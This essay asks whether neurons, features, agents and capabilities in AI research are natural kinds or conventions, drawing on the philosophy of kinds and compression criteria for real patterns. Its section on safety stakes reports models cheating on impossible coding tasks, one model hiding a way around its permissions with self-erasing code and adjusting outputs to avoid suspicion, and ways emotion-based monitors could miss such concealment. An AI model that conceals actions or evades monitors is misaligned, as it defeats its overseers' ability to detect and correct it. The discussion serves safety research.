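# Whether neurons, features, agents and capabilities in AI research are natural kinds or conventions

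## The question and the words it concerns

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) explain the systems they study in terms of units such as neurons, features, agents and capabilities. They report that a neuron responds to a certain phrase, that a feature stands for fear, that an agent repaired a piece of software, or that a new model has a capability its predecessor lacked. In using these words, they divide a network into neurons or features, the world into agents and everything else, and a model's performance into separate abilities. These divisions might exist in the systems whether or not anyone looks for them, or they might come from the researchers, who need pieces of a manageable size to talk about.

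In philosophy, a natural kind is a grouping that reflects the structure of the world, so what is true of some members gives reason to expect the same of others. A convention is a grouping whose boundary depends on its users' choices or interests, though it can still be sensible and useful. Some of the four words may name natural kinds and others conventions, and for some the answer may be a matter of degree.

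### Networks, training and language models

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a picture, into numbers and passes them through a series of steps, or layers. Each layer takes in numbers from the layer before it and computes new ones. These intermediate numbers are the network's activations. In the simplest design, which Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, describes in a short primer, a neuron is a weighted sum followed by an activation function:

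a = φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, b is a constant, and φ is a nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights stay fixed while the activations change from one input to the next.

During training, a learning algorithm runs the network on examples, measures the error in its output and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. Engineers choose how many layers and neurons a network has, but not what any given neuron responds to. The network's millions or billions of weights have no labels, unlike the variables in an ordinary program, which its programmer named and can explain. Researchers therefore have to find the meaningful parts after training, if there are any.

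Training also involves chance, because the weights start at random values and the examples usually arrive in random order. A random seed is the number that fixes these choices. *PolyPythias* (2025) adds nine new seeds at each of five model sizes to an existing set of five training runs, making fifty in all. Training went much the same way in most runs, with a few outliers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the predictions of models that differ only in their seed. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log[p(x)/q(x)], which is zero when two probability distributions p and q are identical and grows as they separate. The models' predictions first converged sharply, then diverged, then slowly converged again, though the smaller models never completed that last step. Seeds matter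 to the question of units because a unit that appears under one seed but not another may be an accident of one training run, but it could still be a real part of that network.

A language model is a neural network that learns from text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Given some text, it assigns a probability to each possible continuation. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing (pretraining) and then adjust it to behave as a helpful assistant (post-training). They compare models using benchmarks, which are standardised tests on a fixed set of tasks. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a small benchmark of unfinished sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", after which a model should give "have" a higher probability than "has".

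### Four words, with an example of each

In most current language models, each layer has one block that moves information between positions in the text and a second block that then processes each position separately. A language model's neurons are normally the activations inside the second block. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or about 459,000 in total. Arora and Wu's team singled out one neuron in layer 23 while studying questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They multiplied its activation by factors between 0 and 2 and left the rest of the model alone. For most of their 50 questions, this was enough to change the model's top answer from the capital (Austin) to the state (Texas).

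The example of a feature comes from Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026). Researchers had the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions. They ran the stories back through the model and extracted the pattern of activations characteristic of each emotion. Then they gave the model messages from a user who reports taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and varied only the dose. As the dose rose towards a lethal level, the "afraid" pattern grew stronger and the "calm" pattern weaker. Here "feature" can mean either a property of the input, in this case something like alarming danger, or the internal pattern that represents it. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, complain that researchers shift between the two senses. They recommend calling the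 represented property the content and the internal element the vehicle, as philosophers do.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as an AI system that pursues goals with little or no human oversight, using tools and interacting with its environment. One of its examples is Manus AI, which searches the web, develops software and makes purchases online. The language model is only one component of such a system. Additional software, called scaffolding, connects the model to a memory, a browser and other tools, and people call the whole assembly the agent.

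A capability is what a model can reliably do. A high test score is not enough to show a capability, because a model can score well on a benchmark whose questions were in its training data. Freiesleben gives an example about concepts that also applies to capabilities. A child has learned addition if she can correctly solve moderately difficult sums she has never seen before. She may do this with positive numbers but fail when one of the numbers is negative. We can then ask whether she has part of one capability or all of one of two separate capabilities, and similar questions recur with AI systems.

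### Arbitrary, interest-based and natural groupings

A conventional grouping need not be arbitrary, though people often treat "natural or conventional" as though it meant "real or made up". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) separates three cases. Trajan's column, the number two and Julius Caesar form an arbitrary group, and studying the column will reveal nothing about the number. Culinary vegetables form a group because of what cooks want. Samples of zinc belong together because of what zinc is, so a chemist who measures the melting point of one pure sample can expect the same result from the next, whatever her purposes.

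All three have counterparts inside a network. The neurons whose index number ends in seven make an arbitrary group. The 171 emotion words make an interest-based list, since researchers chose them from human vocabulary. Such a list can still include natural kinds, so the pattern behind "afraid" may or may not mark a natural division in the model. Even a grouping that is very useful to engineers isn't necessarily natural, since its boundary may depend entirely on what they want to do. Philosophers disagree about what more a natural kind requires, and about whether there are any.

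### One unit, or one kind

Asking whether neurons, for example, are real tends to combine two questions. The first is whether a particular thing is one unit, with a boundary that separates it from its surroundings. The second is whether all the things that share a name form a kind.

Whether something is one object and whether it belongs to a natural kind are separate questions. A jade pebble is one object, but jade is not a natural kind of mineral, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, because two distinct minerals go by that name. A finding about a pebble of one mineral need not hold for a pebble of the other. Zinc is a natural kind, and everything in the crucible is still zinc after a metalworker melts two lumps of it together, but it is a matter of taste whether one object survived, none did, or a new one came into being.

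*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) searches Llama 3.1 8B for groups of neurons that work together across many prompts. One group has six neurons, each in a different layer, and makes the model favour words that begin with a vowel after the article "an". Removing any one of the six had almost no effect, but setting all six to zero changed the model's predictions drastically, with a median KL divergence of 4.99 from the originals. The predictions hardly changed (median 0.053) when the researchers kept these six, plus four neurons that are active on a large share of all prompts, and silenced the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers.

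Each of the six is clearly a single neuron, because the architecture gives it its own coordinate. But the group is a better candidate for the working unit that follows "an" with a vowel. In the same family of models, rescaling the capital-city neuron alone was enough to change most answers, while losing one member of the "an" group has almost no effect. So a researcher who has learned how much one neuron matters to the output cannot assume that another matters to the same degree. Neurons do share the properties that the architecture imposes on all of them, so inferences about their arithmetic carry over from one to another. Whether neurons form a kind therefore depends partly on which inferences one wants the word to support.

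### What hangs on the answer

Some plans for making AI safe depend on what these words refer to. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) wanted a way to be confident that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate anyone. They thought a promising approach was to identify every feature in the model and check each one. The list of features would have to be complete, because showing that something is absent requires searching everywhere. *Critiques of Interpretability*, an online textbook chapter, calls this approach enumerative safety and objects that risk often comes from high-level behaviour rather than individual features.

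Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, questions whether such a list of features exists at all in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*. For example, "dog" could be one simple feature or a compound of "greyhound" and all the other breeds. He also imagines a model that represents coloured shapes by combining one of three colours with one of three shapes. Six features describe this model, but a method with room for a longer list might instead learn nine, one for each combination, such as "red square".

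Both lists account for every coloured shape, but that coverage is not enough for a safety check. Suppose that only red squares are dangerous. An inspector who reads the list of nine coloured shapes will find the dangerous entry. An inspector who reads the list of six, which names colours and shapes separately, will find "red" and "square", each harmless alone, and will pass the model as safe. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has a single true decomposition, and they would judge each decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. A catalogue of features could do well by that standard and help to catch deception without showing that nothing dangerous remains.

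There is already such a dispute about the emotion patterns. Anthropic found that strengthening the "desperate" pattern made Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheat more often on impossible programming tasks, and suggested monitoring such patterns as an early warning of misbehaviour. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) suggests that the model may instead represent situations (few options left, someone watching, no way back), and that the 171 patterns may capture only the part of each situation that people describe in emotional language. The monitor would miss anything outside those 171 human-chosen directions.

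Peiris points to two episodes that Anthropic documented for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. In one, the model used self-erasing code to hide a way around its permissions. In the other, it widened a confidence interval to avoid looking suspicious. Anthropic's published analysis of these episodes used other tools and gave no readings for the emotion patterns. If the patterns were flat while the model was concealing something, a monitor built on them would miss the concealment. Peiris also stresses that the extra cheating often came with no desperate language, but this is weaker evidence, since an internal state can affect behaviour without showing in the text. Measuring the emotion patterns during the concealment episodes would decide between the interpretations. Peiris proposes this experiment but reports no result.

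Laws and company policies refer to capabilities. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks, documents that typically commit a developer to certain protective measures once a model reaches a set threshold. The European Union's AI Act likewise ties its notion of systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities". Such rules work only if people can distinguish the capability in question from others and recognise when a model has it, and both can be difficult. The skill that lets a model write useful software also lets it write malicious software, so a threshold for the latter may not correspond to a separate ability. And in 2025 several developers had not established that their new models could help novices develop biological weapons, but added safeguards because they could not rule it out.

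Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that the complexity of the software tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every seven months. Other agents control robots or answer customer complaints, and the trend extends to them only if they share more than a name with software agents. Peiris cites a study by Payne in which three leading models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. If agents resemble one another as samples of zinc do, the three models are good evidence of how others would act. If the word "agent" is more like "jade", which covers two different minerals, the result may be correct for those three models in those simulations but a poor guide to the next agent someone builds.

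## Natural kinds, conventions and the positions between them

Philosophers have tried for a long time to say what zinc has that jade lacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists six criteria that they often propose for a natural kind, some more contentious than others:

1. Its members share some natural properties.
2. What is true of some members supports inferences about the rest.
3. The kind figures in laws of nature.
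4. The members form a kind and do not merely have one property in common. All white things share a colour, but few people would call them a kind.
5. Kinds form a hierarchy, so if two of them overlap, one lies wholly inside the other.
6. Kinds are categorically distinct, with no smooth transition from one to the next.

### Chlorine, jade and species

Chlorine does well on nearly all of these. Every chlorine atom has 17 protons in its nucleus, and this number determines how the atom bonds with others. As with zinc, what chemists learn from one sample therefore applies to others, and they can state as a law that chlorine reacts with hydrogen to form an acid. The next element, argon, has 18 protons. No element lies between the two, because a nucleus can only contain a whole number of protons.

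The hierarchy is less secure, even in chemistry. An element's isotopes, which differ in their number of neutrons, all fall within that element. But a physicist who studies radioactive decay has reason to group unstable atoms together whatever their element. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives tritium, a form of hydrogen, and carbon-14 as examples. The group of unstable atoms overlaps with hydrogen and with carbon, but it neither contains them nor lies inside them. Under the fifth criterion, the elements and the unstable atoms therefore can't both be natural kinds, though neither looks like a mere convention.

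Jade is the name of two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Both are tough, often green, and polish well, so a carver can learn from one piece what to expect of another. A chemist can infer much less, no law of nature concerns jade as such, and its members form two kinds rather than one. Jade does not fit the hierarchy either, because jadeite is a pyroxene and nephrite is an amphibole, so the category includes parts of two separate mineral groups. On the sixth criterion, the clearest natural break is within the category, between jadeite and nephrite.

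Philosophers used to regard biological species as the best examples of natural kinds, before the chemical elements took over that role. But no sequence of genes belongs to all members of the fruit fly species *Drosophila melanogaster* and to nothing else, and the same is true of other species. Knowing an organism's species still supports good inferences, such as that a duck will almost certainly have webbed feet. That is harder to call a law, since a duck that hatched without them would still be a duck. Michael Ghiselin and David Hull argue that a species is one large individual, spread over space and time, with organisms as its parts, rather than a kind.

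Species seem to fit the hierarchy, since each organism belongs to one species and each species to one genus, but only after biologists have settled what a species is. One definition groups organisms that interbreed, and another groups them by common descent. Organisms that reproduce asexually belong to a species only under the second definition. Species also evolve gradually, so there may be no moment at which a population passes from one species to another.

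Few scientific categories outside physics and chemistry would meet all six criteria, but if only the first two were required, white things would count as a natural kind. The main theories of natural kinds differ in which criteria they require.

### Essentialism and property clusters

Essentialists hold that each natural kind has an essence, a property that all and only its members have and that explains the other properties they share. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam made this view popular in the 1970s. Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the rivers contain a liquid that looks and tastes exactly like water but consists of different molecules. Most people judge that this liquid is not water. Kripke made a related point about gold. If its yellow colour turned out to be an optical illusion, we would conclude that gold is not yellow, not that there is no gold. Kripke held that something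 is gold because it has atomic number 79, not because it looks like gold. On the essentialist view, inferences about a kind succeed because the essence produces the same further properties in every member.

Nathan Salmon objected that such arguments depend on the hidden premise that being the same substance consists in having the same chemical structure, and that anyone who grants this has already accepted that substances have essences. The examples also simplify the chemistry. Liquid water contains several kinds of ion besides H₂O molecules, and the constant interactions among these ions and molecules give water its familiar properties. Structure alone also doesn't settle which similarities count. Uranium-235 and uranium-238 have the same number of protons but differ in how radioactive they are, so a chemist has a reason to group them together even though a nuclear engineer has a reason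 to separate them.

Brian Ellis, a strict essentialist, defends the sixth criterion by arguing that if one kind shaded into another, we would have to draw the line ourselves, and then "it becomes our distinction, not nature's." Magnus (2012), in *Scientific enquiry and natural kinds*, replies that a vague boundary does not require anyone to draw a sharp one. His example is the colloid, a material such as paint or mayonnaise in which fine particles of one substance are suspended in another. The official chemical definition puts the size of the particles "roughly" between a nanometre and a micrometre. A mixture with smaller particles is a solution, but no exact size separates the two. Paint still differs from salt water, whatever chemists decide to call them. Magnus's reply seems right, and it means that a difference of degree inside a neural network can still be a natural one.

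Species cause essentialists the most trouble. Ellis leaves them out. T. E. Wilkerson proposed that the true kinds of living things are much narrower than species and may have only one member each. Slater, in *Less Work for Theories Natural Kinds*, points out that Wilkerson was not asking biologists to change their classifications, so his theory does not contradict biology. But it has little to do with the categories biologists use, and a kind with a single member can't help anyone learn about one organism by studying another.

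Richard Boyd, who developed his theory with species in mind, holds that a natural kind is a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. For example, humans are rarely taller than 2.5 metres, partly because children inherit most of their characteristics from their parents, and very few parents are that tall. A mutation or a disordered gland can produce a giant, but such extreme growth causes serious illness and often an early death, so giants have fewer children and remain rare. No single property is necessary for membership, and the boundary of the cluster can be vague, but inferences from one member to another are still reliable because the mechanism keeps the properties together.

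Carl Craver doubts that this theory is as realist as it looks. He thinks it still depends on convention, because someone has to decide when two mechanisms count as the same and where one ends and the next begins. *Taxonomy, Polymorphism, and History* argues that a theory that looks for similarities among individuals cannot account well for the lasting differences within many species. Human blood types are an example, since different genes produce them and no mechanism pushes everyone towards the same type.

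Slater's own theory requires only that the cluster be stable, so that finding some of the properties makes the others probable. Because it doesn't require a mechanism, it is easier to apply to a system whose inner workings nobody understands yet. But it leaves open why the properties occur together, and therefore when they might stop doing so.

### Promiscuous realism and conventionalism

John Dupré's "promiscuous realism" rejects the hierarchy, the sharp boundaries and the idea that there is one correct way to sort things. One of his examples is the lily family, which included garlic and onions in the botanical classification he relied on. (Botanists have since moved both to another family.) People call plants from many branches of the family lilies, but they don't use the name for garlic or onions. They group lilies by their looks and set garlic and onions apart because they eat them, while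 botanists classify plants for other purposes. Dupré counts both groupings as natural, since each rests on similarities that the plants really have. Philip Kitcher has defended a similar pluralism about species.

The usual complaint is that this lets in too many classifications. George Reisch argued that it would put creationist classifications on the same footing as those of evolutionary biology. Magnus answers for Dupré that a classification of organisms has to help people predict and explain what organisms are like, and that the creationist one does not. Wilson, in *Promiscuous Realism*, objects more modestly that biologists may be able to combine their various definitions of species into one integrated conception. In a reply with the same title, Dupré (1996) concedes that this could happen but thinks the evidence is against it. He says that evolutionary, ecological and anatomical facts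 are connected, but that there is no good reason to expect them all to pick out the same groups. Asexual organisms support his view, since they have common ancestors but do not interbreed.

Conventionalists deny that our classifications follow divisions in nature. Weak conventionalists say only that the categories people use are unlikely to match such divisions, even if there are some. John Locke seems to have held this weaker view in the seventeenth century. He thought real species, if there were any, would differ in their hidden fine structure, which scientists had no means of discovering. He also expected gaps between real species, and saw only smooth gradations. His view was reasonable at the time, but chemists have since found such a gap between chlorine and argon, in the kind of hidden structure Locke thought was undiscoverable. Daly (1998), in the *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy*,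 describes a more recent argument from Bas van Fraassen, who thinks scientists need only concern themselves with what can be observed. If so, they can do without hidden essences whether or not these exist.

Strong conventionalists say that no natural divisions exist. On their view, scientists construct the chemical elements and quarks much as a society constructs gender roles. The sociologist Steve Woolgar wrote that "there is no object beyond discourse." Ian Hacking replied by comparing two categories with social histories. Paediatricians in Denver introduced the category of child abuse in 1961, and its meaning shifted as lawmakers, police and teachers took it up. In the 1990s people in Britain reported cases of "satanic ritual abuse", and a long investigation substantiated none of them. People constructed both ideas, but investigators found real instances of only the first, which would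 be hard to explain if there were nothing beyond discourse.

### The argument from interests

Much of the appeal of conventionalism comes from a short argument, which applies to neurons and features as easily as to lilies:

1. People group these things together because doing so serves their interests.
2. If people group things together because it serves their interests, then their interests fix where the group's boundary lies.
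3. If people's interests fix where a group's boundary lies, the group is not natural.
4. So this group is not natural.

Dupré accepts the first premise and need not dispute the third, but he rejects the second. Wilkerson, who disagrees with Dupré about much else, illustrates the point in a passage that Magnus quotes. Gardeners care which plants survive the British winter and a zookeeper may not, but which plants survive depends on the plants and the winter, and the gardener can get it wrong. The same holds for the capital-city neuron in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers found it because they chose to ask about state capitals, but their choice does not explain why rescaling the neuron changed the model's answers.

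Magnus defines a category as a natural kind for a field of inquiry if that inquiry could not succeed without it. "Planet" is then a natural kind for astronomy, and would be even if nobody did astronomy. He applies the same definition to baking. The television cook Alton Brown classifies baked goods by how they are mixed, because the mixing method determines how they rise. By this standard a cupcake is a cake, not a muffin, and a cheesecake is a custard pie. Brown says his cheesecakes were terrible until he began to treat them as custard pies. Wanting to bake well is a human interest, but some classifications serve that interest better than others.

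The best conventionalist answer comes from Chakravartty, in *Last Chance Saloons for Natural Kind Realism*. He distinguishes the view that our interests might filter kinds, directing our attention to some of the many that already exist, from the view that they might constitute kinds, so that a grouping becomes a kind only because we treat it as one. Dupré needs the filtering view. Chakravartty agrees that the similarities among things are real and that statements about kinds can be objectively true, but he denies that the categories themselves exist independently of us.

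His argument is a dilemma. Things resemble one another in countless ways, so a realist has to say which of the resulting groupings are kinds. If the realist chooses the important ones, or the ones that scientists use, then human preferences determine what counts as a kind, as conventionalists claim. (Some philosophers look for a more neutral standard in how far a category compresses data, an idea that goes back to Daniel Dennett's "real patterns", but Chakravartty objects that different purposes call for different degrees of compression.) If the realist instead accepts every grouping that supports successful inferences, then money is a kind that exists independently of our thinking, which is absurd, because nothing is money unless people believe that it is.

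The second half of the dilemma is weaker. A realist can exclude money by asking what would happen if everyone stopped thinking of it as money. The coins would weigh the same but would no longer buy anything, whereas hardy plants would still survive the winter. This still leaves the realist with an enormous number of natural groupings, so Chakravartty has a point that "natural" no longer picks out a privileged few. But the remaining disagreement matters less than it seems to for someone who wants to make predictions, because both sides accept that real similarities can support an inference and that people can be wrong about what those similarities are.

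The second premise is therefore false as a general rule, but it is true of some groupings. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of footwear under $100. The buyer's budget sets that boundary, and studying the shoes would not reveal it. One has to examine each grouping to find out whether the premise is true of it.

Laura Franklin-Hall suggests a way to do this that also allows for differences of degree. She proposes that natural kinds are the categories that would serve both us and inquirers whose aims and abilities differ somewhat from ours. A person who cared only about how materials behave in a centrifuge would sort them by density and might never arrive at the chemical elements, so even the elements might not serve inquirers whose interests were very different from ours. Ereshefsky and Reydon, in *The Grounded Functionality Account of Natural Kinds*, object that nobody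 can check what merely possible inquirers would choose. This is a fair criticism of her proposal as a definition, but the proposal is still useful as a practical guide, because real researchers often have different aims, and one can see whether they end up with the same categories.

With so many theories available, Hacking eventually concluded that philosophers should stop talking about natural kinds altogether. Slater traces the disagreement to conflicting demands. Philosophers want one theory to cover every category scientists use, fit what scientists actually do, and identify what in the world each category corresponds to. The more varied the categories, the harder it is to say anything informative about all of them. He recommends asking less of the theory. For example, a laboratory's category of samples to keep at minus 70 degrees is useful and far from arbitrary, but the theory does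 not need to count it as a natural kind.

### Kinds of things that people make

Unlike zinc, neural networks are built by people, so it can seem that any units they contain must also be human inventions, and therefore conventions.

This confuses the origin of the things with the origin of the grouping. Magnus gives several examples. Breeders made the collie, but biologists still classify dogs with wolves because the two are related. Darmstadtium, element 110, is made in laboratories, which had produced fewer than a hundred atoms of it when he wrote. Physicists readily count it as a natural kind, since its structure and decay follow from the same physics as those of any other element. Even a car model supports inferences. A 1969 Plymouth Valiant that has spent its life outdoors will probably have rusty fenders and a sounder body, and someone who has seen one in a junkyard knows roughly what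 to expect of another.

André Kukla distinguishes three ways in which something can depend on people, and Ereshefsky and Reydon use his distinction to show which of them matters. Material dependence means that a thing exists only because people made it. A chemist who synthesises a new compound does not choose its melting point, and her prediction of it may be wrong. Causal dependence means that people's beliefs help to bring a fact about, as when a rumour that a bank will collapse leads its customers to withdraw their money. Investigators can form and test hypotheses about these facts too.

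Constitutive dependence is different because people's decisions alone determine the kind. Ereshefsky and Reydon give the example of Canadian permanent residents. The government decides who belongs to this category, and no experiment could show that the government had misunderstood what a permanent resident is. They conclude that a kind is natural as long as it depends at least partly on some aspect of the world beyond human interests and actions, and that only constitutive dependence rules this out.

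The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that bismuth germanate, an entirely synthetic compound used in particle detectors, is a less obvious natural kind than an artificial element. But the compound's origin does not seem to matter. If a geologist found the same crystal in a rock, chemists would not have to revise anything they had learned about how it behaves.

A neural network depends on people mainly in the material sense. Engineers build and train it, but nobody designed the group of six neurons that favours a vowel after "an". AI also has categories that depend on people in the constitutive sense. If a regulator defines a "large model" as one whose training used more than a certain amount of computing, the definition alone settles which models are large.

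So the fact that people make neural networks shows neither that their units are conventions nor that they are natural kinds. Slater objects that Ereshefsky and Reydon's condition is very general because it does not specify which aspects of the world a good category must depend on. A great many groupings of neurons would meet it. The original worry is also partly right. The psychologist Susan Gelman, who separates natural kinds from artefacts, observes that artefacts vary a great deal. People could have made networks differently, just as they could have made cars differently. What someone learns from one Valiant applies to other Valiants, but only some of it applies to cars in general. Similarly, a discovery about one network may hold only for networks of the same design.

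### Kinds that change when people name them

Some kinds depend causally on people in a way that makes them unusually hard to study. Hacking calls these interactive kinds. His best-known example is multiple personality disorder, which psychiatrists now call dissociative identity disorder. Once doctors describe the condition and begin to diagnose it, patients learn what the diagnosis involves, and some come to behave in ways that fit it. The diagnostic criteria and treatments change in response, which again changes who receives the diagnosis and how they act. Because of this feedback, philosophers also call such kinds looping kinds.

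Unlike chlorine, people react to what others call them, and some researchers ask whether labels could affect AI systems in a comparable way. Such reactions are not enough to make a category a pure convention. Ereshefsky and Reydon point out that brain states and biochemical processes also underlie dissociative identity disorder, and that psychiatrists can be mistaken about how patients will behave. But an accurate description of an interactive kind, one whose members react to being classified, can go out of date because publishing it may change the people it describes.

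## Compression and prediction as a criterion of reality

Chakravartty's dilemma leaves realists needing a standard that does not depend on anyone's preferences. Dennett (1991) proposed one in *Real Patterns*, while defending the reality of beliefs. He compared beliefs to centres of gravity, which are only mathematical points, but which physicists need. He contrasted these with the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he had ever lost, which is just as well defined but useless. Centres of gravity are useful because they help to describe real patterns, and Dennett used information theory to define when a pattern is real.

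### Nine hundred dots

Dennett's example is a black-and-white image with ten rows of 90 dots. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, so the image shows five black bars. He printed six versions, with different amounts of random noise.

One way to send such an image is to list the colour of every dot in order. This list, the bit map, takes 900 bits whatever the image shows. Often a shorter message will do, such as "ten black, ten white and so on, except for dots 57, 88, …". On Dennett's criterion, a pattern is real if some description that uses it is shorter than the bit map, whether or not anyone has found that description. Naming every image would not provide such a description, because there are 2⁹⁰⁰ possible images and a system that names them all needs names 900 bits long.

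Suppose that noise flips each dot with probability p. Once the receiver knows about the bars, the rest of the message only has to identify the flipped dots. With an efficient code this takes about 900 × H(p) bits on average, where H is the binary entropy:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H is zero when there are no exceptions to report. It reaches 1 when p is one half, because any given dot is then as likely to fit the bars as not.

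| Dots flipped | Bits for the exceptions | Bits saved, before describing the bars |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73 | 827 |
| 10% | 422 | 478 |
| 25% | 730 | 170 |
| 50% | 900 | 0 |

The message also has to describe the bars, so at 50% noise it is slightly longer than the bit map. Dennett's sixth image has this much noise. The same program printed it and the others, but the bars are no longer in it.

The criterion only classes a pattern as real or not, but the size of the saving also indicates how unlikely the pattern is to be an accident. There are fewer than 2⁸⁹⁰ messages shorter than 890 bits, so they can describe fewer than one in a thousand of the 2⁹⁰⁰ images. A saving of more than ten bits is therefore rare in pure noise, provided the describer chose the code before seeing the image.

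Someone describing the data can also miss a pattern. Identifying each exception by its number takes ten bits. At 10% noise there are about 90 exceptions, so listing them takes about 900 bits, and someone using this method would wrongly conclude that describing the dots as bars saves nothing. No general procedure finds the shortest description of every dataset, so failing to compress some data does not prove that they have no pattern.

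### Rival patterns in the same data

Dennett connects compression with prediction by imagining two people who bet on the next dot. Jones bets on the bars and accepts an error rate of, say, 25%. Brown has noticed that much of what Jones treats as noise follows a complicated rule, and he expects to be wrong only 5% of the time. Brown tells Jones that the bars are a mere appearance. Jones answers that he is getting rich and that his bets take far less work. Dennett counts both patterns as real because both men do better than chance. Astrology fails this test because nobody has got rich by betting on its patterns.

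If the aim is to copy the image exactly, the better pattern is the one that gives the shorter message. Brown's exceptions take about 258 bits to list and Jones's about 730, so Brown's message is shorter unless his rule takes at least 472 bits more to state. But people often want something other than an exact copy. Engineers use Newton's mechanics although Einstein's is more accurate, because the errors are small and the calculations are much easier.

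Dennett also imagines Jones and Brown interpreting a woman called Ella by attributing beliefs and desires to her, a method he calls the intentional stance. Their interpretations mostly agree, but Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones does not. Even if Brown is right, Jones may have been right on other occasions when Brown was wrong. Dennett accepts that in many cases one interpretation would eventually prove more reliable, but he thinks that two could remain equally reliable in the long run, with no further fact to show which describes her real beliefs. That possibility is enough to show that two patterns can both be real and still support different predictions.

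### Indispensable patterns

James Ladyman and Don Ross wanted a stricter standard that would not multiply real patterns or make them depend on an observer's tolerance for noise. In *Every Thing Must Go* (2007), they require a pattern to be projectible, meaning that it supports predictions about unobserved cases, and indispensable, meaning that no simpler pattern could replace it. Ladyman makes this a general test of existence in *Patterns All The Way Up*: "to be is to be a real pattern".

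Their definition measures simplicity by the number of steps the shortest program takes to produce a pattern. Suñé and Martínez, in *Real patterns and indispensability*, restate it in terms of Kolmogorov complexity. K(D) is the length of the shortest program that outputs a dataset D, and K(D|P) is the length of the shortest program that does so when it can use P as an input. A pattern P is then real if, for some dataset D:

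- P carries information about D, so K(D|P) is smaller than K(D); and
- nothing simpler than P is enough to reproduce the whole of D.

Suñé and Martínez show that these conditions do not pick out the indispensable patterns. They join three random strings of 200 megabytes each, A₁, A₂ and A₃, into a string A. Their dataset D is A written out twice, so its shortest description takes about 600 megabytes. They then add 200 megabytes of unrelated random digits to A₁. The resulting 400-megabyte string carries information about D because it contains A₁. Nothing simpler than this string can reproduce D, since that takes about 600 megabytes, so the string counts as real even though half of it is unrelated to D.

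Their remedy is to call a pattern Q dispensable if a simpler pattern P makes it redundant, so that K(D|P,Q) = K(D|P). The padded string is dispensable because A₁ alone is just as informative about D. In a network, the same rule would exclude a group that combines the six neurons that favour a vowel after "an" with a hundred others that contribute nothing.

This removes padding but still leaves many overlapping patterns. A₁, A and the first half of A₁ all pass the new test, because nothing simpler carries the same information. The repeated stretch has definite ends, but the definition gives it no priority over its parts. Suñé and Martínez also acknowledge that anyone can make a random string "real" by writing it twice and calling the result a dataset. They want only datasets from actual research to count, but leave open what should qualify.

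### Simple interpretations

Before looking for a pattern in a physical system, someone has to turn the system's states into data, and a sufficiently elaborate interpretation of those states can introduce a pattern. A Santa Fe Institute article on the philosopher Tyler Millhouse describes researchers who scanned a dead salmon's brain and found a signal that correlated with taking another person's perspective. They did it to warn neuroscientists against over-interpreting scans. Millhouse proposes that the more complex the interpretation a pattern requires, the less real the pattern is likely to be.

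*A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation* (Millhouse 2019) applies the compression criterion to the question of what a physical system computes. An interpretation consists of two functions. One maps states of the system to states of an abstract machine, and the other maps the machine's inputs to physical interventions on the system. The interpretation must also be right about what would have happened with other inputs. Millhouse ranks rival interpretations by their Kolmogorov complexity and prefers the simplest.

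Anyone can interpret a ticking clock as playing chess by using a long enough table to pair every tick with a move, but the table has to contain the whole game, so the chess is in the table rather than the clock. No simple way of interfering with the clock would correspond to playing a different opening, either. A much simpler interpretation works for a chess computer, and it correctly predicts how the computer responds to a new move.

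The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so a compression criterion might still depend partly on convention. Millhouse (2018), in *Virtual Machines and Real Implementations*, notes that changing the reference machine (the computer the programs are written for) can lengthen the shortest programs by at most a constant. That constant hardly matters for a very large dataset, but for an image of 900 dots it could be larger than the whole saving from compression. Millhouse's measure is also graded, so it can rank interpretations without settling how simple an interpretation must be for the system to really perform the computation.

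### Whether every pattern is real

McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, argues that no criterion of this kind can work. His argument runs as follows:

1. Structures in the world cause patterns in data, and these patterns are the only evidence of the structures.
2. A pattern is a component of a dataset. For any dataset E and any pattern A of the same length, E = A + R, where R is the remainder. Every dataset therefore contains every pattern, with more or less noise.
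3. If only some patterns correspond to structures, investigators must be able to detect a difference between those patterns and the rest. They may not assume in advance which structures exist, or rely on a cut-off of their own choosing.
4. Neither prediction nor compression provides such a difference.
5. So if any pattern is real, all of them are.

Scientists find several patterns in the same data. Mean sea level is about 20 kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles because the Earth rotates. It is about 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka because mass is unevenly distributed inside the Earth. At Panama, the Pacific is about 20 centimetres higher than the Atlantic, partly because of tides, currents and water density. An oceanographer who studies one of these patterns treats the others as noise.

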